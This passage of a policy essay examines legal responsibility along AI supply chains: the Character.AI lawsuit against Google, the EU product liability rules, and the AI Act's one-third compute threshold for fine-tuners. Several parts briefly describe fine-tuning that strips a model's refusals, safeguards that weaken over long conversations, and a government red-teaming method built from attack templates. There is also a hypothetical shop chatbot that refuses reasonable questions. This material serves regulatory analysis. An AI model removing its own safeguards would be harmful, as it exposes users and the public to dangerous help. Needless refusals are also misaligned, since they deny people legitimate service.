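Google said it had neither the knowledge nor the involvement that this claim requires. Conway found it plausible, given the alleged internal reports about LaMDA's dangers, that Google knew a product built on the same model was defective. She also distinguished Google's help from Twitter's in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not substantially assisted the terrorist group ISIS by letting it use the site like everyone else. Google's service was different, she wrote, because only highly sophisticated customers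 could get it and Google had adapted it to the start-up's needs.

Google's own safety research therefore became evidence against it. A supplier that had never studied its model would have been harder to sue for aiding and abetting, because it would have known less. This conflicts with Suchman's recommendation that makers find out where they stand and what their technology does. But the component claim does not depend on knowledge, so ignorance would not have protected Google from it. Google had acted on its concerns by refusing to release LaMDA, but Garcia alleged that it then helped its former employees release something similar.

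### The settlement and later cases

Google continued to deny any part in the app. Its spokesperson said that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google did not create "any component part" of the app, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025). Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable as a maker of component parts.

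A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached a settlement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, ABC17 News reported, so no jury decided whether the defendants were liable. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

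Conway's order is a trial court's preliminary ruling, which other courts don't have to follow. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, groups it with social media rulings in which courts looked at how software is designed and did not exclude it from product liability altogether. But *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), published in March by a University of Minnesota law journal, still described it as unclear whether courts would extend strict product liability to language models.

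The rulings since then have not settled the question:

- In July 2026, a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. That is a defamation case, so it does not turn on whether the AI is a defective product.
- A Los Angeles judge upheld a verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* describes that case, which concerned social media.

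Other suits are closer to Garcia's. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple have sued Google over its Gemini chatbot's effect on their 13-year-old daughter, who used it on a school-issued laptop. Google both trained Gemini and offers it as a chatbot, so that case could show whether a chatbot is a product, but not what happens when one company supplies the model and another builds the product.

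Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. The winning bidder for the app and its AI models offered more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court still has to approve both deals, with a hearing planned for 7 and 8 December.

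If the sale goes through on those terms, people with older claims may have to compete with other creditors for the proceeds while the app continues under a new owner. That gives them a strong practical reason to sue a supplier like Google, which can pay.

### A model sold to strangers

Google's alleged relationship with Character Technologies was unusually close. Most developers of general-purpose models have never employed their customers' founders, and many sell access to almost anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* interprets the order as a warning that cloud providers and foundation model developers could face liability too. They could be sued, but a claim against a supplier that did not help design the product would be much harder to win.

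If the Kumma bear harmed a child and the family sued OpenAI, they would have to show that OpenAI's model itself was defective, unless OpenAI had helped FoloToy with the design. A defect is easier to show in a thermostat, which has one job, than in a model that people use for thousands of purposes. An explicit answer can be acceptable for an adult but dangerous from a teddy bear, so OpenAI could argue that the defect was FoloToy's decision to put the model in the toy.

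The family would have a better argument if the fault appeared in every product that used the model, as the weakening of safeguards in long conversations might. A court might consider that weakening a defect in the model, or it might decide that OpenAI's public warning was enough and FoloToy should have designed the bear to allow for the problem.

Aiding and abetting would also be hard to prove, because a standard API open to everyone is more like Twitter's service than the one Google allegedly adapted for a single customer. OpenAI's position would have been worse if it had read PIRG's report about the bear and kept supplying FoloToy. The rule therefore gives suppliers more reason to act on reports of harm than to look for harm themselves. Helping with a customer's safety design could even increase a supplier's legal risk, since a parts supplier can become liable by helping to design the product.

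A court could reasonably treat an open-weight model as a part of the product built on it, even if the developer never knew who had downloaded the model. Conway's remark about public technology may not protect the developer, because she was discussing technology *similar* to LaMDA, whereas a company that downloads a model puts the developer's actual work into its product.

### The EU's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) answers some of these questions in advance. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.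 A Kumma bear sold in Europe in 2025 would normally fall under the old rules, but a software update that substantially changes a product can bring it under the new ones.

The directive expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or on a remote server. Its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, name AI systems as an example but exclude pure information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The pharmacy chain in the earlier example could argue that a wrong dose is also just bad information. Its customer could answer that a person wrote the newspaper's advice, while the software itself produced the wrong dose. The customer seems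 to have the better argument, but a court would have to decide.

A component can be intangible, and its maker is liable if the component is defective and makes the finished product defective. The finished product's maker must have integrated the component or agreed to its integration, but the component's maker need not have helped. If all four companies behind the pharmacy app did business in the EU, the directive might apply to them as follows:

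| Company | Likely position | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Maker of a component | The model was not defective, or the fault came from the design of the app |
| Fine-tuner | Maker of a component, and of a new product if it changed the model substantially | The fault lay in a part its changes did not affect |
| Reseller | Perhaps maker of a component, since the app needs its service to work | Its service was not what made the app defective |
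| Pharmacy chain | Maker of the finished app | The app was as safe as people were entitled to expect |

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and supplies it to others becomes liable as a maker. Where product safety rules do not define a substantial modification, the directive's test applies. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard or change or increase the existing risk. Turning a general model into one for questions about medicines changes its purpose, but the base developer may well have foreseen that. Courts will also have to decide whether a developer whose licence lets anyone alter a model has agreed to the alteration, which could keep the change within the developer's control.

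A mechanic who replaces a car's brakes can defend their work by showing that they didn't touch the steering. This defence is harder for a fine-tuner, who may struggle to show that any part of the model was unaffected, because the model uses the same weights for every subject.

Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This would protect a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model, but not a company that builds the model into a product it sells. The exemption is less clear for a large company that gives away weights to attract business. Some popular open-weight models may not count as open-source software, because they restrict use or come without the code and data behind them. If a hobbyist's model causes harm, the exemption leaves the company that adopted it to pay, although the hobbyist knows best what went into the training.

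### Who pays when several companies are liable

Under the directive, companies liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can collect the whole amount from any of them. If the pharmacy's customer wins €500,000 and the fine-tuner is bankrupt, the customer can collect it all from the pharmacy chain or the base developer, provided the court holds that company liable too. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others. A small software firm can agree by contract that the company using its component will not seek a share from it, but the contract cannot remove the injured person's rights.

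Florida mostly abolished joint and several liability in 2006, and its rule for dividing fault covers product liability claims. If a Florida jury had put 60% of the fault on Character Technologies and 40% on Google, Google would probably have owed only 40% of the damages. If the start-up had gone bankrupt, its share might never have been paid.

The directive also makes it easier to find out what happened further up the chain. A person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume the product defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the person need only show that one is likely, and the court must then presume it. The importer of a product from outside the EU can be liable alongside the maker. If the injured person cannot identify any liable company based in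 the EU, a shop can be liable too unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. European buyers of a toy like Alilo's rabbit would therefore have someone to sue without first finding out which model was inside it.

### Compensation after harm, testing before it

Damages can pay for an injured person's treatment or compensate a family, and the prospect of paying them gives companies a reason to prevent harm. A base developer that expects to pay for harm caused by dangerous toys might demand test results from toymakers or charge them more. Bloomberg Government advises companies to record their tests because the results are a crucial defence in court. However, the less likely anyone is to trace a harm to a particular supplier, the less reason that supplier has to prevent it. Secret settlements also limit what other companies can learn from a case.

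A court also rules too late to tell companies which of them should run which tests. Conway held that companies creating a foreseeable risk they can control have a duty "to lessen the risk or see that sufficient precautions are taken". She did not have to decide whether Google should have tested the model with teenagers, whether the start-up should have tested the app, or how long the test conversations should have lasted. The next company to build such an app could therefore still leave those tests to its supplier after reading her order.

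The EU directive defines a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so it does not assign tests either. But a court must presume a product defective if the injured person shows that it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Liability is therefore easier to establish where another law, such as the EU's AI Act, already imposes duties on a particular company.

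## The EU's one-third rule for companies that modify a model

The EU's AI Act gives AI companies duties that apply before any harm occurs, so it could settle in advance some questions that a court in a damages case decides too late. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on the duties of a model's maker only if it counts as having made a new model. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, set the threshold for fine-tuning at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and few fine-tuners come near that.

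### Models, systems and deployers

Under the Act, an AI model becomes an AI system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. In the pharmacy example, the base developer and the fine-tuner make models, and the pharmacy chain's app is a system. The "provider" of a model or system is the party that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation or professional that uses a system. The pharmacy chain is the provider of its app, a care home that used the app for its residents would be a deployer, and a customer using it at home for themselves is neither.

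Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build systems on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The technical documentation must include test results, but none of the four duties requires providers to test for danger.

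Article 55 adds that duty for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, whose faults or misuse could cause large-scale damage. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must test them, including by trying to get past their safeguards. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

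The duties for an AI system depend on what it is used for. A system is high-risk if, for example, it ranks job applicants or is a safety component of a medical device. Its provider must manage the risks, keep logs and arrange for human oversight, and its deployer must follow the provider's instructions. The provider of an ordinary chatbot mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. The Act sets no specific duties for most systems, and the European Commission cites an estimate of 85%, made when it was preparing the Act.

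The pharmacy's app might be high-risk if it counts as a medical device, but FoloToy's Kumma bear probably would not be high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, counts a system as a safety component only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and Kumma's chatbot is meant to entertain. The AI Act would therefore not require FoloToy to run the long test conversations that would have revealed the bear's faults.

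Resellers are harder to classify under the Act. It defines a distributor as a company that makes an AI *system* available, which does not clearly cover a company that sells only API access to a model. When a model is hosted on a hub for download, the Commission treats the developer who uploaded it as the provider, not the hub. If a reseller sits between OpenAI and the maker of a toy like Alilo's rabbit, it may have no duty under the Act to tell either company about the other.

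### The documents that must pass downstream

A model's provider must give companies that build on the model a description of its intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and information about its training data. The Commission's list does not mention safety test results, but Article 53 also requires the provider to give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A provider that knows its model's safeguards weaken in long conversations would arguably have to tell a toymaker that builds on the model.

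Article 53 names companies that build AI systems as the recipients of the information. A fine-tuner that sells only a model is not obviously one of them, although it needs the information just as much. Free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless they have systemic risk. The Commission reasons that an open release already makes a model transparent, but a fine-tuner cannot learn from published weights which safety tests the developer ran or how the model did on them.

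Article 25 goes further for high-risk systems. If a company gives an existing AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the company becomes its provider and takes over the original provider's duties. This depends on the new purpose, so a pharmacy chain that turned a general chatbot into a medical device would become responsible for it even if it did not train the model.

The 2026 amendments strengthened what the original provider must then hand over. The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 25* lists technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This is close to what Suchman meant by a partial translation. However, the original provider doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A cautious company could put that condition in its terms and withhold its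 list of failure modes.

Suppliers of AI models used in high-risk systems must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The amendments explicitly added models to this rule, and the exemption for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. The rule seems hard to apply when a company downloads the weights without ever contacting the developer. The Commission's AI Office may publish template contract terms, which would help companies that are in contact with each other.

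The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that builds on a model and does not receive the required documents can complain to the AI Office, which has real power over the company's supplier.

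### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act mentions that companies can fine-tune models into new ones, but it has no test for when this has happened. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test. In principle, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because these changes are hard to measure, the guidelines use the amount of computing as an indicator. The company counts as a provider if its training took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

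Many developers keep secret how much computation they used to train the original model. A fine-tuner that can neither find nor estimate this figure uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. The second threshold is based on 10²³ because the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training exceeds that many operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

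A company whose modification exceeds the one-third threshold only has to add its own changes to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data it used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the company must notify the Commission and take on all the testing and reporting duties in Article 55.

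A customer that fine-tunes a model through an API may not count as the modifier. The guidelines leave this to a case-by-case assessment, in which control of the weights may be an important factor. OpenAI kept the weights of every model its customers fine-tuned, which is a good argument for holding OpenAI responsible for those versions.

A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. If a developer has clearly excluded use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product it sells there, the second company counts as the model's provider and would have to document training it had no part in.

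The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 2026 amendments left Article 53 unchanged and did not write the one-third rule into law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission raised the figure of 10²⁵, the fixed threshold for models with systemic risk would rise with it.

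### The arithmetic for a typical fine-tune

For many large language models, the guidelines allow a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to work out how the parameters should change.

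A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose the company behind the medicines model fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, enough text to fill several hundred novels. This takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 50,000 times below the threshold.

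| Tokens used to modify the model | Operations | Compared with the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 times below |
| 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 500 times below |
| 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 63 times below, but at the fixed threshold for a company that cannot estimate the original figure |
| 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | At the threshold |

If the modifier updates all the parameters, their number is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The test is then whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. Almost nobody outside the largest AI companies has 5 trillion tokens to train on.

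The third row shows that the rule can be much stricter when a company doesn't know how much computing went into the original model. A company planning a large modification therefore has good reason to ask the developer for that figure. The medicines company does not need to ask, because its computing use is about 1/800 of even the fixed threshold.

The 70-billion-parameter model was also trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the Act does not presume that it has systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates it, its developer has no duty under Article 55 to test it for severe misuse, and the fine-tuner has no duties as a model provider. Qi and colleagues showed that cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, yet the Act's rules for models do not require anyone to check whether the medicines version still refuses to help with poisoning.

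### Composer 2 and the threshold

Cursor may be one of the few companies the rule covers. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into its base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot did, or about nine times the one-third threshold.

Robinson may have counted computing differently from the Commission. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate answers for the model to learn from. Under the guidelines, only computing that directly contributes to changing the weights counts for models without systemic risk, which may exclude the computing used to generate those answers. But Composer 2 would come down to the threshold only if eight-ninths of Cursor's computing were excluded.

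Cursor could also argue that a model for programming is not general-purpose. The guidelines exclude models that are competent only at a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess. But this argument would be hard to make, because Cursor's model started from a general one and can probably still do much of what that model could.

If Cursor is a provider and offers Composer 2 in the EU, it has to document its own training. It would have to test for severe risks only if the base model or the finished model has systemic risk. The base model's training counts towards the finished model's total, so Composer 2 would pass 10²⁵ operations if training Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴.

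The documents would go to the authorities on request and to companies that build on Composer 2. Programmers who only use Cursor's product would not receive them, so even under the rule they might not have learned that their assistant was based on Kimi.

### Why the Commission set the line so high

Many developers fine-tune models, and most of them are small. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If every modified model made someone a provider, the AI Office could not read all the paperwork, let alone check it. Large companies could absorb the cost of compliance, but start-ups might give up, which would leave the market to the developers whose models they modify.

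A threshold based on computing power also lets companies work out before training whether they will cross it. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson described the related test for general-purpose models as fairly straightforward. Testing whether a change has made the model significantly riskier would be better, but a small company may be unable to tell and two regulators may disagree. The guidelines also accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, and computing spent only on safety tests does not count toward the threshold.

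The Commission also bases the rule on its view that a base developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. For the most advanced models, the rule therefore leaves the base developer responsible for the risk from fine-tuning that uses little compute, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggest it should.

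This defence covers only models with systemic risk, so it does not address smaller models that stop refusing harmful requests or give wrong doses. Those are the problems ordinary fine-tuners are best placed to find.

### What computing power fails to measure

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it is a worse proxy for safety because it measures the amount of training but not the content. The one-third rule therefore treats fine-tuning a model on a hundred million tokens of school maths the same as fine-tuning it on a hundred million tokens of hacking exercises.

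Even capabilities can improve a great deal with little extra compute. Williams and colleagues cite research by Tom Davidson and others that estimated how much more training compute would produce the same benefit as various improvements. Most improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning involved typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Some improvements, such as software that lets a model plan and carry out a long task, involve no training, so they could never reach the threshold.

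A company that trains a new model with just over 10²⁵ operations takes on the Act's heaviest duties, but one that uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify a model originally trained with 10²⁶ takes on none of them, because the threshold for modifications is a third of the original model's computing. The Commission argues that each token takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed limit would catch small changes to big models. That justifies a relative threshold, but it doesn't explain why there is no upper limit as well.

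Several companies may also fine-tune a model in turn. If four companies each add 10% of the compute used to train the original model, none of them reaches one-third, though together they add 40%. The guidelines have no rule for adding up changes made by different companies, and the fourth company may not know that the first modified the model.

The Commission could still try to treat a dangerous fine-tune that used little computing as a new model, because the one-third figure is only "indicative" and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model. But its FAQ says modifiers become providers specifically when they pass one third, so a small company that relied on the FAQ would have good reason to feel misled if the Commission did so. The guidelines also say that the Commission's approach may change as technology and the market evolve, and that more modifiers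 may cross the threshold as they use more computing. That growth would not bring in dangerous modifications that use little computing.

### Other ways to regulate fine-tuners

Williams and colleagues published their paper four months before the guidelines. They compare three approaches, which governments could combine.

Regulating fine-tuners directly would let an authority act against the company that made the dangerous change. The duties could range from registering or updating a model card to showing that the modified model is safe. One difficulty is the number of fine-tuners. Another is that a fine-tuner may not know enough about the original model to recognise what it has broken, especially if it has only API access.

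The second approach requires base developers to reduce the risks of later modification. They could test what fine-tuning might do, check customers, monitor fine-tuning on their own servers, and build in a safety margin for likely changes. Several developers already do some of this. But most of these controls are impractical for open weights, and a developer that answers for changes its customers make may forbid useful changes or monitor customers closely. The authority would also have no direct way to stop a fine-tuner who ignored the developer's limits.

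Governments could instead pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and liability for harm. Courts can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw, and careful companies avoid needless paperwork. But the companies that most need guidance can ignore it most easily, and victims may struggle to prove what happened inside the model, as the cases against AI companies suggest.

The paper recommends starting with guidance and rules for base developers, and adding duties for a limited group of fine-tuners if modified models turn out to cause enough harm. A fine-tuner would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the fine-tuner had knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had other reason to believe it had created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer or a large improvement in the model's abilities in a dangerous field. The fine-tuner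 would register with an authority and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had addressed the risk.

This would apply to someone who deliberately removes an advanced model's refusals, however much compute that takes. Williams and colleagues suggest an exemption where the base developer has shown that the model cannot pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. Under that exemption, a worst-case test like the one for gpt-oss could spare thousands of fine-tuners any paperwork, and developers would have a reason to run one.

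The proposal does less to address accidental changes to a model's safety. A company that trains a model on harmless data and never retests it has not knowingly changed its safety, and may have no reason to suspect a problem. Testing for one could bring the company under the rules, which gives it a reason not to test. Requiring anyone who supplies a modified model commercially to run a short test before and after the modification would remove that incentive, although someone would have to decide which tests count.

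For one kind of harm, the EU has adopted a rule that applies regardless of computing power. The 2026 amendments forbid companies to put an AI system on the EU market if it foreseeably produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards against this. They gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply. The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get round them, and providers must respond to reports of misuse. A small company with a cheap fine-tune has the same duty as a large one, though what counts as reasonable depends on the system and how the company released it. The ban covers AI systems, so it may not apply to someone who publishes only the modified weights.

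## Can one link carry the responsibility? The answers tested against the cases

In nearly every case so far, some party in the release chain could have found the danger before an outsider did. The table compares the cases on the four questions drawn from Suchman's account.

| Case | Who could see the danger | Who could change its cause | Who tested | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation demonstrations (Widder and Nafus's interviews) | The engineer who assembled them | The same engineer, by choosing other components | The engineer, for speed and accuracy but not bias | Nobody, since he left it to clients |
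| Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face | Fine-tuners, and anyone who compared both versions | Fine-tuners, and downloaders in their own copies | Outside researchers, for a small sample | Nobody |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | OpenAI, until it released the weights | OpenAI, with outsiders reviewing the method | OpenAI, to reviewers it had chosen |
| Alilo's rabbit | Alilo | Alilo, and whoever supplies the model | PIRG | Alilo, when shops stopped selling the toy |
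| Composer 2 | Cursor, and Moonshot for the base model | Cursor | Neither company said | Cursor, to its users, but only for leaving out the base model's name |
| Kumma | FoloToy and, in part, OpenAI | FoloToy, while OpenAI could cut off access | PIRG, then FoloToy | FoloToy, to PIRG and OpenAI; OpenAI, to journalists |
| Character.AI | Character Technologies and, allegedly, Google | Character Technologies | Unknown, because no trial took place | Both companies, in a settlement |
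| An ordinary fine-tune under the EU's AI Act | The fine-tuner | The fine-tuner | Nobody has to | Nobody has to, as the model's provider |

The party that could see the danger could usually also change its cause. FoloToy could have held a long conversation with its bear and then rewritten the bear's instructions, but it had little reason to look. Companies mostly answered for a danger after bad publicity or a lawsuit, with OpenAI's work on gpt-oss the main exception. But the table probably exaggerates how visible such dangers are, because a fault that nobody could find would not have become a case.

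How a developer releases a model affects its ability to mitigate harm more than its ability to test the model. OpenAI could test gpt-oss before release as thoroughly as any model it keeps on its own servers. After release, it could not withdraw copies of gpt-oss, even from an attacker, whereas it could cut off FoloToy's access to its hosted models within a day. Hosting a model also lets a company monitor its use, but Kumma's owners heard about the problem from PIRG before they heard from OpenAI.

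For testing, the bigger difference is between accidents and deliberate misuse. To test for accidents, the tester has to know the product, because an explicit answer is a fault in a teddy bear but may not be one in a chatbot for adults. Help with a biological weapon is dangerous in any product, so testing for misuse requires knowing what the model can do once somebody has trained away its refusals. Also, a parent who hears a toy say something alarming has good reason to report it, while an attacker who finds a weakness will keep quiet and use it.

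### The base developer carries it

The gpt-oss case is the best argument for this answer, because OpenAI ran one good test that spared thousands of later companies from doing work that few could have done as well. With open weights, the developer is also the last party that can stop the release.

A developer makes some decisions that no one else can correct. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) call this dispersed control in *AI Supply Chains*. In a simplified version of their definition, b is how the developer builds its model, f is everything a later company does to adapt it, and f(b) is the product's behaviour. Control is dispersed if the developer can change b to some b′ for which no adaptation f′ available to the later company makes f′(b′) equal to f(b).

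For example, the developer of a hosted model might replace it with a version that is worse at arithmetic. The pharmacy chain could not restore the correct doses by rewriting its instructions. Blaming the chain for that error would be unfair, unless it kept the app running after learning of it.

Alilo's rabbit is the hardest case for this answer. If the toy does run on GPT-4o mini, OpenAI seems not to have known, so it could not have tested the toy. It could still test its models in long conversations with pretend children, whoever its customers were, but it could not devise such tests for every product people might build, from toys to pharmacy apps.

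Leaving all the mitigation to the developer creates a different problem, because a developer that cannot tell whether its model is running in a toy or a sales assistant has to choose one standard for both. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a shop whose chatbot refuses reasonable questions about cleaning products, BB guns or sex toys because the model's developer treats those subjects as unacceptable. The shop loses customers over a safeguard it did not choose. A developer that had to answer for every toy would have good reason to make such refusals more common.

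### The application builder carries it

An application builder knows who will use the product and can test the version those people will use. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) show how much a builder can do. Most of them work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, where they tested two chatbots intended for the public.

They first listed the harms that mattered most for a government service: undesirable content such as hate speech, unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or law, and political statements that could make the public service look partisan. They collected 1,600 basic prompts and applied templates of known attacks to them, which produced 33,600 harder prompts. They sent these to the chatbots and used a language model to judge whether each chatbot had refused. The safety score was the percentage of safe answers.

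This method tests the application without looking inside it, so the builder needs no help from the base developer. The score also covers any instructions, documents and filters the builder has added. Goh and colleagues say the tests revealed risks early enough for the development teams to deal with them before release, although they give no scores in their account of the pilot.

They intended only a rough check against simple or common attacks by a reasonably knowledgeable user. They set no general pass mark, because acceptable risk depends on the application, and they warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk. A chatbot with a poor score may still be safe enough to release if its users have to log in, presumably because people are less likely to attack a service that can identify them. The builder can require logins more easily than the base developer can.

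The method would need changes to protect users in some of these cases. Goh and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations for later work, but Alilo's rabbit and Kumma gave their worst answers late in long conversations. Goh and colleagues also use refusals as a practical sign of safety. That works for a chatbot that should not give medical advice, but the pharmacy's app is meant to give it. An app that refused every question about doses would score perfectly but be useless, and if it did answer, a pharmacist would have to check what it said.

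Putting everything on the builder can also be unfair. According to AIhub, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a position that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A small company that cannot inspect its model, and had to accept its supplier's terms, could easily end up in that position. Goh and colleagues recognise the risk of shifting the burden away from base developers, and say that tests of applications should "complement, not replace" the developers' own tests.

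This answer fails completely for gpt-oss. Someone who downloads the weights to get help with a biological weapon doesn't need an application, so there may be no builder to carry the responsibility. If there is a builder, it may be a toy company with no biologists and no way to find out what a hostile fine-tuner could make the model do. It would also be dangerous for thousands of small companies to try to find out.

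### Why testing the parts is not enough

If neither end of the chain can do all the testing, every company could test its own part as a compromise. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, explain how this can still miss failures. They use "cascade" for the way components affect one another as data passes between them, where one can strengthen, weaken or cancel another's effect.

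In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies this as a mental health crisis, the system selects a crisis plan, and an open-weight model writes a reply to match. The company receives a formal report about somebody who was briefly stressed. The database found relevant messages and the model followed the plan it received, so separate tests of those two components might have found nothing wrong. Even the outside service may have met its standards, since the messages look worrying together.

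Testing the finished chatbot could reveal the overreaction if a tester thought to try a mild complaint from a busy employee, but it might not show which component to fix. Neumann and Singh therefore want evaluators to test models and applications and also trace effects from one component to the next. They propose this as a research direction and do not measure how often cascades cause harm.

Such failures can kill people. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known incidents between 1985 and 1987, and three patients died. Nissenbaum discusses the case in a 1994 article reprinted in Weckert's anthology *Computer Ethics* (2007). The maker had reused software from earlier models and assumed it was safe because those models had caused no similar injuries. The earlier machines had the same software problems, but mechanical safety devices had kept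 them from surfacing. The Therac-25 relied much more on software for its safety. A company that moves a model from a product with strong filters to one without them could make the same mistake.

People can also misjudge which changes are worth testing. In another article in Weckert's anthology, the computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn describes a major American telephone failure in 1991. It followed a change to three lines of a program that had millions of lines. Nobody tested the change because it seemed insignificant. Most fine-tuning looks just as insignificant when measured by computing power, as the EU does.

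Somebody therefore has to test the assembled product, and the application builder is the party that always has it. But when the product fails, the builder will need the other companies to say what they changed and help find the cause.

### One party pays, whoever was at fault

Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for defective consumer software and for other software with a large effect on society and individuals. This would avoid much of the argument about fault. Producers of spoiled milk and owners of escaped circus tigers are already strictly liable.

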